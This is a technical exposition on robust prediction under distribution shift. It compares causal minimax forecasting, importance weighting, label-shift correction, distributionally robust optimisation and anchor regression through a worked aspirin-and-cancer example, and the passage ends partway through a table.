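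For bounded losses such as Brier loss, the minimax predictor is the one a modeller would learn in the worst-case environment. The paper places this predictor at level 3 because it replaces the changeable mechanism with a chosen one. Surgery is equivalent to learning in an environment where the changeable variable is uniform and unrelated to its causes. The paper uses van Ommen's example to prove that the two environments can differ, since α is 0.5 in the surgery environment and 0.586 in the worst case.

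The minimax predictor is easier to obtain here than the word "counterfactual" suggests. With no hidden causes, a modeller only has to multiply P(D) and P(Z | A, D) by the worst-case policy and apply Bayes' rule. The paper does not conclude that everyone should use this predictor, since graph surgery could do better on average in its experiments with reweighted hospital records.

### When is a stable predictor minimax optimal?

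The proof by Rojas-Carulla and colleagues works if the adversary can turn every input outside the invariant set into noise. In Γ, the adversary can change only the changeable mechanisms, so the proof applies if changing those is enough to turn all of these inputs into noise.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, give a condition that a modeller can check on the graph when there are no hidden causes and the label's mechanism is invariant. The modeller finds the changeable variables that the label directly affects, then everything downstream of them. If the label has no arrow to any of those downstream variables, the surgery forecast that uses all the stable inputs is minimax optimal.

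Under this condition, the adversary can cut the changeable variables off from the label. Everything downstream of them then carries no information about the label beyond what the other inputs give. The surgery forecast reduces to P(D | W), where W contains the inputs that are neither changeable effects of the label nor downstream of such effects. The adversary's change leaves the joint distribution of D and W unchanged, so the rest of the earlier proof applies.

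The aspirin graph fails the condition because cancer affects pain, which aspirin also affects. If aspirin had no effect on pain, the condition would hold. A hospital could then prescribe aspirin at random, making it useless as evidence without changing what can be inferred from pain. The best rule would be to forecast P(D | Z) and ignore aspirin.

Surgery can also be optimal when the condition fails. In the running example with a prevalence of 20%, nobody takes aspirin under the worst-case policy. Aspirin use is then unrelated to cancer, so surgery gives the right forecast for everyone under that policy. For an aspirin-taker with pain, surgery gives a cancer probability of 11.1%, which is within the range the robust solution permits. Surgery therefore achieves the minimum worst-case loss of 0.267. Surgery is optimal up to a prevalence of 3√2 − 4, or about 24%, and by symmetry from about 76%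 upwards. Between those values, its worst-case loss is above the minimum. Whether a stable predictor is optimal can thus depend on the probabilities as well as the graph.

The other condition in the 2019 paper, that the surgery forecast does not depend on the changeable variable, is not sufficient. The paper's example is the front-door graph, in which a changeable variable M affects the label only through Z, and a hidden cause affects both M and the label.

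Suppose that patients are of two hidden types, equally common, and that doctors choose one of two drugs (M) for each patient. Each drug suits one type. Each drug also usually produces its own blood reading (Z), but 10% of patients have the other drug's reading. Patients never relapse if they have the reading usually produced by the drug that suits their type, and the others have a 50% chance of relapse. The surgery forecast is a 25% chance of relapse for every patient, whichever drug they take. If doctors always choose the unsuitable drug, this forecast has a Brier loss of 0.575, while the loss from forecasting 50% for everyone is never more than 0.5.

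The proof in the paper assumes that the surgery forecast has the same expected loss whether or not M is related to the hidden cause. In this example the loss is only 0.375 when they are unrelated. (The theorem concerns continuous variables, but adding a little noise to each variable here would not reverse the comparison.)

### Choosing among stable predictors

A graph usually permits several surgery estimators, which use different subsets of the stable inputs. It may seem obvious that using all of them is best, since each carries invariant information. Liu and colleagues prove that this can be wrong. In a graph with the same structure as the aspirin case, the surgery forecast that uses pain can have a higher worst-case loss than one that uses no inputs at all. (The probabilities printed with their example are inconsistent, but others establish the point.)

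Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, pain is equally common in the sick and the healthy. With aspirin, 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy have pain. The surgery estimator gives a cancer probability of 10% to anyone not on aspirin, 50% to aspirin-takers with pain, and 1.2% to aspirin-takers without it. If a hospital gives aspirin to all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones, the surgery estimator has a Brier loss of 0.207, compared with 0.18 for forecasting 10% for everyone.

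This weakness may not show up in source data. At a hospital that gives aspirin to a random half of its patients, surgery has a loss of 0.145, so a search based on held-out source data would select it over the constant forecast. The 2019 paper describes surgery as the best of all stable predictors, but its proof relies on this kind of search. The proof therefore shows only that surgery has the lowest loss on source data, and another stable predictor may have a lower worst-case loss.

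Liu and colleagues instead estimate the worst-case loss of each candidate. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the changeable mechanism, so at least one worst-case mechanism is deterministic, meaning it assigns one value to each combination of causes. They train a neural network to find such a mechanism. To save time, they evaluate only one candidate from each group that the graph shows must have the same worst-case loss.

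They tested this on data from an Alzheimer's study, predicting a score for everyday functioning from brain scans, demographic details and genetic information. They divided the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three, and repeated this three times. The graph they learned from the data did not meet their optimality condition, so they had to compare subsets of the 25 stable inputs. Grouping the subsets reduced the number to compare from about 33.5 million to 25,307, and the estimated computing time from 6.4 years to 42 hours. The largest mean squared error in any test group was 0.890 for the subset they chose and 1.069 for the one selected by source validation. The age groups were uneven, with only 27 patients under 60, so the difference between these errors is imprecise.

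Choosing better among these predictors may still not reach the minimax optimum. The running example has only two candidates, the prevalence and the surgery forecast that uses pain. The procedure would correctly choose the surgery forecast, but its worst-case loss is 0.444, and the rule that guarantees 0.343 is not among the candidates.

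## Why does importance weighting not solve the problem?

The methods so far use no data from the target. But a hospital about to adopt a diagnostic model often has records of its patients' aspirin use and pain, even if it doesn't yet know who has cancer. Importance weighting is the most common way to use unlabelled records like these. It gives more weight to source patients whose inputs are more common in the target than in the source. Later papers usually credit the idea to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

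### How weighting works

Write Pₛ and Pₜ for the source and target distributions, and x for a patient's inputs. The expected loss of a rule Q in the target is

Σ Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(d | x) · L(d, Q(· | x))

with the sum running over x and d. Nobody can estimate this directly without target labels. Under covariate shift, however, Pₜ(d | x) equals Pₛ(d | x), so the same expected loss is

Σ Pₛ(x) · Pₛ(d | x) · w(x) · L(d, Q(· | x)), where w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

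This is an average over source patients, with each patient's loss multiplied by w(x). The modeller estimates w from the two sets of inputs, then fits the model to the weighted source data.

The weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit every part of the data. A straight line can't fit a curved relation everywhere, and the weights make it fit best where target patients are common. With enough data, a fully flexible model learns the same Pₛ(d | x) whatever the weights.

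If some target patients have inputs that never occur in the source, computing w(x) requires dividing by zero. Even with full overlap, a few source patients with very large weights can dominate the fit. Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, point out that different samples give the large weights to very different patients, so the fitted model is unstable and often overconfident. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, prove guarantees for unbounded weights that hold when the average squared weight is finite. This condition is easy to violate. For example, if an input is normally distributed with the same mean in both settings, the condition fails when the input's standard deviation in the target is at least √2 times that in the source.

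Shimodaira's remedy was to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which brings them closer together. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) averages over models fitted with different degrees of weighting. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses a method that adds a preliminary regression model to cancel the main effect of errors in the weights. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates weights with no upper limit. All of this work assumes that the probability of the label given the inputs stays the same.

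### Why the aspirin forecast doesn't move

The running example has neither of these practical troubles. Suppose that α is 0.9 in the source and 0.5 in the target. Every combination of inputs is common in both, and the largest weight is only 1.364:

| Inputs (for either value of A) | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Source probability that D differs from A | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
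| Z = 0 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.556 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = 1 | 0.275 | 0.375 | 1.364 | 0.182 | 0.667 |

Among source patients, 22.5% take aspirin and have both pain and cancer, while 5% take aspirin and have pain but not cancer. Weighting multiplies both figures by 1.364, so the forecast probability of cancer for patients who take aspirin and have pain stays at 0.818, and q stays at 0.182. Any weights that depend only on the inputs would give the same answer, because they cancel out of the odds.

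Weighting does change a simpler model's predictions, but not nearly enough. If a model omits pain and predicts from aspirin use alone, weighting raises its probability that D differs from A from 0.100 to 0.136. The true probability in the target is 0.5.

Weighting is also misleading as a way to test a model. The source predictor's Brier loss in the target is 0.686, but the estimate from the weighted source data is only 0.223.

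Weights that also depend on the label would work. The right weight is Pₜ(a | d) / Pₛ(a | d), which is 0.556 for patients whose A equals D and 5 for the others. It changes the 22.5% with cancer to 12.5% and the 5% without it to 25%, which gives the correct q of 0.667. But to calculate them, the modeller has to know the target's prescribing policy.

### Adding labelled patients from the target

If the hospital has a few confirmed diagnoses, the modeller can pool them with the source data. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, analyse this pooling when the relation between inputs and label differs between the two datasets. At each input, they compare the datasets' "votes", the share of patients with one label minus the share with the other. For aspirin-takers with pain, the source vote is 0.175 in favour of cancer and the target vote is 0.125 against it. The pooled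 data favour the right label only if the source gets less than 0.125/0.300, or about 42%, of the total weight.

More source data cannot remove uncertainty about how the source relates to the target. Chen and Feng study a class of problems where the boundary between the two predicted labels may be tilted in the source. They find that, ignoring constant factors, m source patients are equivalent to ms²/(1 + mτ²) labelled target patients, where s is the strength of the useful signal in the source and τ limits the tilt. With s = 1 and τ = 0.1, a thousand source patients are equivalent to about 91 target patients, and adding more source patients cannot raise that number above 100.

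Chen and Feng also consider sources whose labels are reversed, as when α falls from 0.9 to 0. A modeller who knew this could flip the source labels. But if the modeller keeps the original labels and fits a support vector machine (a common type of classifier) with a Gaussian kernel, non-negative weights cannot reverse them. If the target labels also happen to be misleading, every observed label is wrong, and no weighting can produce the right answer. Such samples are rare, but they are common enough to make the best achievable error exponentially larger than it would be without the restriction, provided that the target sample is at most half the size of the source sample.

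### An adversary that chooses the labels

The robust bias-aware classifier of Liu and Ziebart is the closest relative of van Ommen's method in the literature on covariate shift. It assumes, like importance weighting, that P(D | x) is the same in both settings, but it doesn't assume that a limited source sample reveals P(D | x) everywhere. An adversary fills in what the source leaves open:

minimise over Q the maximum over R in Ξ of Σ Pₜ(x) · R(d | x) · [−ln Q(d | x)]

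The set Ξ contains every conditional distribution R(d | x) that reproduces certain statistics of the source data. Each statistic is the source average of some function f(x, d), such as the patient's age multiplied by the label.

This is a maximum-entropy problem again. The robust forecast is the member of Ξ that leaves the label most uncertain for target patients, and it has the form

Q(d | x) ∝ exp( [Pₛ(x) / Pₜ(x)] · θ · f(x, d) )

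with one coefficient in θ for each statistic. The ratio is the importance weight turned upside down. It appears because uncertainty about a patient with inputs x raises the adversary's objective in proportion to Pₜ(x), whereas the source statistics count that patient in proportion to Pₛ(x). The adversary therefore satisfies the constraints by making labels predictable where source patients are plentiful and target patients are scarce.

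Suppose there are two labels and θ · f(x, d) is 2 higher for one of them. If x is equally common in the source and the target, that label gets a probability of 88%. If x is four times as common in the target as in the source, the exponent is a quarter as large and the probability falls to 62%. If x never occurs in the source, both labels get 50%. An ordinary logistic regression would extend its trend into this region and could give one label a probability close to 100% there.

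Fitting θ requires no target labels. The modeller adjusts the coefficients until the forecasts for source patients reproduce the source statistics.

Liu and Ziebart tested the classifier on four public datasets, using 50 deliberately biased source samples from each. They measured log loss in base 2, so a forecast of one half for every case scores 1. The robust classifier had an average loss below 1 on all four datasets. Ordinary and weighted logistic regression had average losses above 1 on three of them, even with heavy penalties on large coefficients. They did better than the robust classifier on the fourth, where the trends they had learned happened to hold in the target.

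The robust classifier can be too cautious. *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017) shows that with few statistics, the adversary can make forecasts uncertain for most target patients, even where source data exist. In the paper's illustration, adding second- and third-order statistics cut the target log loss from 0.74 to 0.53. The problem is worse with many inputs, where forecasts can be close to uniform over much of the target. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) therefore lets the modeller choose how far beyond the source the statistics should hold. Requiring them to hold only for the source inputs gives the robust classifier, and requiring them to hold for all the target inputs after reweighting gives importance weighting.

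### Which uncertainty the adversary covers

In the aspirin case, this adversary has the wrong powers:

| | Robust bias-aware classifier | Van Ommen's game |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary chooses | P(D \| A, Z) | P(A \| D) |
| The modeller fixes | P(A, Z) from the target and some statistics from the source | P(D) and P(Z \| A, D) from the source |
| The forecast guards against | Gaps in the source data | A changed policy |

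Suppose the only statistic is how often D differs from A, which is 10% of the time in the source. Applying the target's true P(D | A, Z) to the source inputs would give 37%, so Ξ excludes that distribution and the classifier's guarantee does not cover it. With α = 0.5 in the target, the forecast for patients with pain is q = 0.166, which is slightly worse than the source predictor's 0.182.

If the modeller instead matches the frequency of every combination of D, A and Z, the source conditional is the only member of Ξ, and q is 0.182 again. Matching only the prevalence gives a forecast of one half for everyone, which is safe but does not depend on the inputs. More source data cannot help the modeller choose between these options, because the source data are already complete.

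### Double weighting and later methods

*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) combines the two approaches. Importance weighting does badly when w(x) is very large for some source patients, and the robust classifier does badly when 1/w(x) is very large for some target patients. Double weighting gives each source patient a weight of min(w, C) and each target patient a weight of min(C/w, 1), where C is a cap. If C = 10 and w = 40, the source patient counts 10 times instead of 40, and the exponent in the forecast for a target patient with the same w is multiplied by 1/4.

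A lower cap makes the estimates more stable but the forecasts less confident. In the paper's error bound, lowering the cap from the largest value of w to half that value has the same effect as quadrupling the number of source patients.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared two versions of double weighting with five alternatives in 21 tests. One of their versions had the lowest or joint lowest classification error in 17. The largest gains were in sorting newsgroup posts by topic, where the error was between 11% and 22%, compared with 34% to 41% for the best alternative. In the aspirin case, though, double weighting still gives q = 0.182 if the model can distinguish every combination of inputs, because the method also takes P(D | A, Z) from the source.

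*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) goes some way beyond covariate shift. Its adversary changes how common different inputs are, while the labels still come from the source conditional distribution. A separate term in the analysis allows for a change in that distribution, which cannot be detected from the unlabelled data.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several sources and lets the adversary mix their label conditionals and move the target inputs slightly. This would help with the aspirin problem only if the source hospitals were varied enough. If the sources had α = 0.9 and α = 0.7, mixing their conditionals would give values of q between 0.182 and 0.462, but the correct value for a target with α = 0.5 is 0.667.

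### Recovering the policy from unlabelled patients

The same unlabelled records become much more useful if the modeller applies the causal assumptions to them. Let μ(d, a) be the unknown share of target patients with label d and aspirin use a. Because P(Z | A, D) is invariant,

Pₜ(a, z) = Σ P(z | a, d) · μ(d, a)

with the sum running over d. The left side comes from the target records and P(z | a, d) comes from the source. For each value a, there is one linear equation for each value of Z and one unknown for each label. The solution is unique if the matrix of P(z | a, d), with a row for each z and a column for each d, has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. With two labels, this only requires that pain is not equally common in sick and healthy patients who have the same aspirin use.

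In the running example, the equations for patients who don't take aspirin are

Pₜ(A=0, Z=0) = ½ · μ(0, 0)

Pₜ(A=0, Z=1) = ½ · μ(0, 0) + μ(1, 0)

Half of all patients are healthy, so μ(0, 0) is α0/2 and the first equation gives α0/4, the entry in van Ommen's table. The modeller can therefore estimate α0 as four times the share of target patients who take no aspirin and have no pain, and α1 as four times the share who take aspirin and have no pain. If each share is 12.5%, both values are 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives the correct forecast, q = 0.667.

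| α in the target | Source predictor, weighted or not | Robust rule | Policy recovered from unlabelled records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.164 | 0.343 | 0.164 |
| 0.5 | 0.686 | 0.343 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 1.339 | 0.343 | 0 |

The last column gives the Brier loss with unlimited records, which is the lowest that any rule could achieve.

The equations do not use P(D). Summing μ(d, a) over a gives the prevalence in the target, so the method works even if prevalence has changed. If prevalence is known to be the same, the conditions are weaker. When A has two values, the matrix for only one of them needs full column rank, because the shares for the other follow by subtraction.

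When the equations have no unique solution, the records still rule out some policies. The robust method can take the worst case over the remaining policies. This smaller set is also convex, because the records add only linear constraints.

### The link to label shift

Without A, the equation becomes Pₜ(z) = Σ P(z | d) · Pₜ(d), which is the standard way to estimate a changed prevalence under label shift. Z is often the output of a classifier, and the matrix P(z | d) is then its confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. The causal version solves the same problem separately for each value of A. Tasche (2023) proves a general result of this kind in *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*. The result requires that anything impossible in the source is also impossible in the target. For example, if the source had α = 1, A would equal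 D for every patient there, and nobody could learn from the source how common pain is among patients whose A and D differ.

Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, study a setting with the same structure. In the aspirin notation, P(D | A) changes and P(Z | A, D) does not. They correct the source forecast with the formula

Pₜ(d | a, z) ∝ Pₛ(d | a, z) · Pₜ(d | a) / Pₛ(d | a)

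and estimate the unknown Pₜ(d | a) by the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between two steps. It forecasts the label of every target patient using the current estimate of Pₜ(d | a), then refits the estimate to those forecasts. In the running example, the probability that D differs from A starts at the source value of 0.1. It rises to 0.136 after one round and 0.180 after two, and eventually reaches the correct 0.5.

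Teisseyre and Mielniczuk tested the method on the records of 33,166 intensive-care patients. They resampled the data so that a disease was equally common in two age groups in the source but much more common among older patients in the target. For chronic lung disease, the prevalence was 5% in the source and 75% among older patients in the target. The method's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for sick and healthy patients) was 0.796, compared with 0.508 with no correction and 0.626 with the better of two label-shift methods. They designed the resampling to make the method's assumption true, and the paper does not establish how well the method works when the assumption is slightly violated.

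### The same records support two forecasts

The modeller cannot tell from unlabelled records which mechanism has changed. In the running example with α = 0.5, a population with the target frequencies of aspirin use and pain could still have the source's P(D | A, Z). This would be covariate shift, and q would be 0.182. If the prescribing policy has changed instead, q is 0.667. The records fit both explanations equally well, so the choice between them depends entirely on the causal assumptions.

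Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, consider a modeller who knows that only a few inputs have shifted along with the label, but not which ones. They prove that unlabelled target data determine the full distribution if, whichever inputs have shifted, the remaining ones are informative enough. The running example has only two inputs, aspirin and pain, so this condition fails if either might be the one that shifted. It holds in the example only because the graph shows that aspirin is the input that shifted.

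The assumption that P(Z | A, D) is unchanged matters just as much. Suppose α is 0.5 in the target, but only 40% of patients whose A equals D are now free of pain, instead of 50%. The equations would give α = 0.4 and q = 0.75, but the correct q is 0.625. The recovered prevalence would still be 50%, so nothing would signal the error.

### How many unlabelled patients are enough?

With a limited number of records, the recovered policy is only an estimate. For α0 = 0.5, its standard error is 0.13 with 100 target patients and 0.04 with 1,000. If the modeller knows P(Z | A, D) exactly, predicting with the recovered policy at α = 0.5 gives a lower average Brier loss than the robust rule once there are about 90 patients. Far fewer are enough when α is close to 0 or 1, where the robust rule is further from optimal. But if the target's policy is the worst case, α = 0.586, no number of records can improve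 on the robust rule.

The number of patients needed also depends on how well pain separates the sick from the healthy. In the running example, the probability of pain differs by 50 percentage points between sick and healthy patients with the same aspirin use. If the difference were 5 points, errors in the observed frequencies would affect the estimated policy about ten times as much, and the modeller would need roughly a hundred times as many patients.

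Collecting more target records does not remove errors in P(Z | A, D). At a source hospital with α = 0.9, only 50 of every 1,000 patients are healthy and take aspirin, so the estimate of how often they have pain is based on a small group.

A modeller can allow for sampling error by taking the worst case over the policies consistent with the records. Suppose 45 of the first 100 target patients have no pain. The estimate of α, averaged over the sick and the healthy, is 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 upwards. The robust forecast is then q = 0.462, the same as for a modeller who knows that α is at least 0.7. However, its guarantee holds only if the interval contains the true value. As more records arrive and the interval narrows, the forecast moves towards the best forecast for the target's actual policy.

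## How does it differ from minimising the worst risk near the training data?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) also chooses the predictor with the smallest worst-case loss, but most versions allow as a target every distribution close enough to the source, or every mixture of groups found in the source data, without specifying which mechanisms may change. In the running example, this difference affects both which diagnosis the forecast favours and the size of the guarantee.

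### Balls and groups

The objective for a ball around the source distribution Pₛ is

minimise over Q the maximum of E(P, Q) over all P with distance(P, Pₛ) ≤ ρ

where the modeller chooses the radius ρ. One family of distances, the f-divergences, compares the probabilities of each outcome x (here, a combination of D, A and Z):

Σ Pₛ(x) · f(P(x) / Pₛ(x))

The function f is convex, with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t · ln t gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence in nats. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the adversary as reweighting the source data. The adversary can make a kind of patient more or less common, but cannot introduce a kind that never occurs in the source.

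The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the source's distribution of outcomes into the target's. The adversary can create new kinds of patients, but each change adds to the distance. This suits problems such as images with slightly altered pixels.

Group DRO uses groups that the modeller can already identify, such as hospitals. If P_g is the distribution in group g, the objective is

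minimise over Q the maximum over g of E(P_g, Q)

Expected loss is linear in the distribution, so the same rule also minimises the worst loss over all mixtures of the groups.

### A ball around the source hospital

The source policy has α = 0.9 and the worst-case policy has α = 0.586. The KL divergence of the second from the first is

0.586 · ln(0.586/0.9) + 0.414 · ln(0.414/0.1) = 0.337 nats

This is a large change, enough to move the mean of a normally distributed variable by 0.82 standard deviations, according to a formula in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022).

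A ball with this radius just reaches the worst-case policy. It also contains distributions where the policy stays the same but the prevalence of cancer is anywhere from 11.5% to 88.5%. In others, the share of patients with A = D who have pain is anywhere from 9.7% to 90.3%, instead of 50%. No change in prescribing policy could have either effect. Yet the ball leaves out many policies that the hospital could adopt, such as a complete reversal (α = 0), which is 2.303 nats from the source.

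The best forecast against this ball is q = 0.417, which guarantees a Brier loss of at most 0.415. In the ball's worst distribution, 77% of patients whose A equals D have pain. Van Ommen's adversary cannot raise that figure above 50%, so the causal guarantee is lower, at 0.343. If the policy does reverse, the forecast chosen for the ball has a loss of 0.680.

Enlarging the ball does not help, because once the radius reaches 0.857 nats, the ball contains a distribution where everyone has pain and D is equally likely to match A or differ from it. The best forecast for patients with pain is then one half, which guarantees only 0.5.

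A Wasserstein ball can be even more cautious. Suppose we measure distance by the average number of variables changed per patient. The worst-case policy is then at a distance of 0.471 from the training distribution. A ball large enough to include it also allows the diagnosis to change for 40% of patients, a distance of 0.40, which is enough to make both inputs useless. The best forecast against the ball is therefore one half for everybody, including patients without pain, whose diagnosis is certain under every policy. A different measure of distance would give a different answer, but choosing one that rules out the wrong changes requires the same causal knowledge as building Γ.

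Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023) make the general objection in *Causality-oriented robustness* that when real shifts run in particular directions, a ball around the training distribution must be large to include a distant target. It then also guards against many distributions that are shifted in directions where change is unlikely.

### Groups can come closer

Suppose the source data come from two hospitals, with α = 0.9 and α = 0.7. Group DRO guards against every α between these values and forecasts q = 0.462. If the second hospital had α = 0.3, the mixtures of the two hospitals' data would include α = 0.586, and group DRO would give the same forecast as van Ommen's game. The guarantee would then hold for all policies, including those more extreme than either hospital's.

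A modeller with data from only one hospital can instead define four groups by diagnosis and aspirin use. Mixing these groups in different proportions changes P(D) and P(A | D) but not P(Z | A, D), so the set of possible targets is Γ plus changes in prevalence. In the running example, group DRO again gives q = 0.586. At a prevalence of 20% it still guarantees only 0.343, compared with 0.267 for van Ommen's game, because group DRO's adversary can make the disease more common.

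| Possible targets | q | Guarantee within the set | Worst loss over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 0.182 | 0.164 | 1.339 |
| KL ball, radius 0.337 | 0.417 | 0.415 | 0.680 |
| KL ball containing every policy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Mixtures of hospitals with α = 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.323 | 0.580 |
| Mixtures of four groups by D and A | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| Γ | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

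Group DRO has a weakness when some groups are harder to predict than others. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, splits a group's mean squared error into the square of its average error and the variance around that average. A shift changes the first part, but group DRO minimises the largest mean squared error of any group, so a noisy group can dominate the fit even if its distribution has hardly shifted.

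Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, assume that the modeller also has unlabelled target data. Their adversary must keep the target's distribution of inputs and may only mix the label conditionals of the sources:

minimise over Q the maximum over weights v of Σ Pₜ(x) · [Σ vₗ · Pₗ(d | x)] · L(d, Q(· | x))

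Here x denotes the inputs, l indexes the sources, and the weights v are non-negative and sum to 1. In a simulation with two sources, this method had a lower worst-case loss over the set than either group DRO or training on the pooled data. As with the similar multi-source method described earlier, the set contains the true target only if the target's label conditional is a mixture of the sources' label conditionals. Guo and colleagues also found that when the sources are very similar or one of them dominates, the method's estimates may not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. They construct confidence intervals that remain valid in those cases.

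### Why a ball may not change the decision

Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that minimising the worst risk over a ball can fail in a more basic way in classification. Their first theorem covers f-divergence balls and 0-1 loss. Each patient's loss is either 0 or 1, so the adversary puts as much weight as it can on the patients the classifier gets wrong. The more errors a classifier makes in the source, the higher the error rate the adversary can produce. Ranking classifiers by worst-case error therefore gives the same order as ranking them by source error, as long as the worst-case error is below 100%.

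In the running example, one rule predicts that the label equals A for patients with pain, and it is wrong for 10% of source patients. The opposite rule is wrong for 45%. An adversary with a radius of 0.337 nats can raise these errors to 41% and 85%, so the first rule still has the lower worst-case error. But over all prescribing policies, the first rule's worst error is 100% and the second's is 50%.

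Classifiers usually train on a smoother loss, such as logistic loss, which two more theorems cover. If f is differentiable, the model can represent any function, and the modeller knows the source distribution exactly, then the robust classifier makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the source, except possibly on inputs to which the adversary gives no weight. With limited data and a restricted model that has a single numerical output, any solution of the robust problem is a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily and makes training more sensitive to outliers.

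These results apply only to decisions, and the predicted probabilities can still change. In the running example, q rises from 0.182 towards 0.5 as the radius of the KL ball grows, but never passes 0.5, so the more probable label stays the same. The causal adversary raises q to 0.586, which changes the more probable label. The results also don't rule out a benefit in regression, where training and use share the same loss.

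Hu and colleagues blame the adversary's freedom to reweight each data point separately. They instead let it change only the proportions of groups that the modeller specifies. They tested this with linear models on eight datasets. On a letter-recognition task, the error under the worst class proportions they allowed was 36.6% for ordinary training, 34.7% for the ball and 22.5% for the group method. Without a shift, the group method's error was 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for ordinary training. On a satellite-image dataset, the group method was no better than ordinary training under the worst class proportions.

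Later work dealt with some of these problems and found others. *DORO* (2021) changes the worst-case loss so that the adversary cannot concentrate on outliers. Sagawa and colleagues showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020) that group DRO does little by itself in a network large enough to fit every training example. The training loss is then almost zero in every group, so the adversary has no high-loss group to put weight on, but the network can still do badly on new members of some groups. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that when models are very large, a broad class of reweighting methods produces models close to those from ordinary training, even with slight regularisation.

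Stronger regularisation can help. Słowik and Bottou (2022) say in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* that simply rebalancing the groups has improved results for the worst group as much as regularised group DRO has. They prove that any solution of a DRO problem with finitely many distributions is a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of them, and a minimum if the losses are convex. The aspirin game has the same structure, since the robust rule is the one a modeller would learn at a hospital with α = 0.586. The mixture is hard to find, and it depends on the set of targets and the loss function.

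### Limiting the causal adversary

Γ has the right shape for a change of policy, but it includes complete reversals that may be very unlikely. A modeller can keep its shape and make it smaller, for example by assuming again that α is at least 0.7 in the target. The best achievable loss, V(α), falls as α rises above 0.586, so the worst remaining policy is α = 0.7, which gives q = 0.462 and a guarantee of 0.323, as before.

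| What the modeller assumes | q | Guarantee | Loss if α = 0.9 | Loss if α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 1.339 |
| α ≥ 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.267 | 0.189 | 0.889 |
| α ≥ 0.7 | 0.462 | 0.323 | 0.250 | 0.580 |
| α ≥ 0.6 | 0.571 | 0.343 | 0.331 | 0.367 |
| Nothing | 0.586 | 0.343 | 0.343 | 0.343 |

Assuming that α is at least 0.7 improves the guarantee by only 0.020, but it lowers the loss at hospitals like the source from 0.343 to 0.250. The resulting forecast does better than the unrestricted one whenever α is above about 0.645, so the assumption can be slightly wrong without doing harm. If the policy reverses, the forecast's loss is 0.580.

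The same limit can be written as a KL ball around P(A | D) alone, with a radius of 0.154 nats. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, put a KL ball around a different mechanism, the label distribution, and keep the distribution of inputs given the label fixed. Their example is an image classifier with an average error of about 24% and errors as high as 80% for some classes. An unlimited adversary would show the classifier only images from its worst class, which they consider too pessimistic.

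*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a radius. The modeller lists plausible input distributions and plausible ways of labelling, such as those from different hospitals and different annotators, then allows every pairing and every mixture of the pairs. The worst case is always one of the pairs, so it can be found by searching a finite list. But the method varies P(inputs) and P(label | inputs) separately, while a new prescribing policy changes them together. In the aspirin case, many of the pairs would combine one hospital's patients with another hospital's diagnoses, which no single policy could produce.

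### Anchor regression

For numerical outcomes, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, learn the directions of possible shifts from differences within the source data. The anchor is a variable that marks where or when each observation comes from, such as the hospital or the year. With separate environments e that make up shares wₑ of the data, the method chooses regression coefficients to minimise

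Σ wₑ · (variance of the errors in e) + γ · Σ wₑ · (mean error in e)²

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, because variance plus squared mean is the mean squared error. A higher γ puts more weight on making the average error close to zero in every environment.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, this objective equals the worst mean squared error over a bounded set of shifts. The shifts must follow directions in which the source environments differ, and √γ sets their maximum size relative to those differences.

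In one of their examples, a hidden variable H affects both the input X and the outcome Y. X is H plus noise, moved up or down by 1 depending on the environment, and Y is X + 2H plus noise. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because X also carries information about H. Their choice of γ = 5 guards against shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24, and the coefficient is then 1.29. The errors follow from the equations:

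| Method | Coefficient | Squared error, shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
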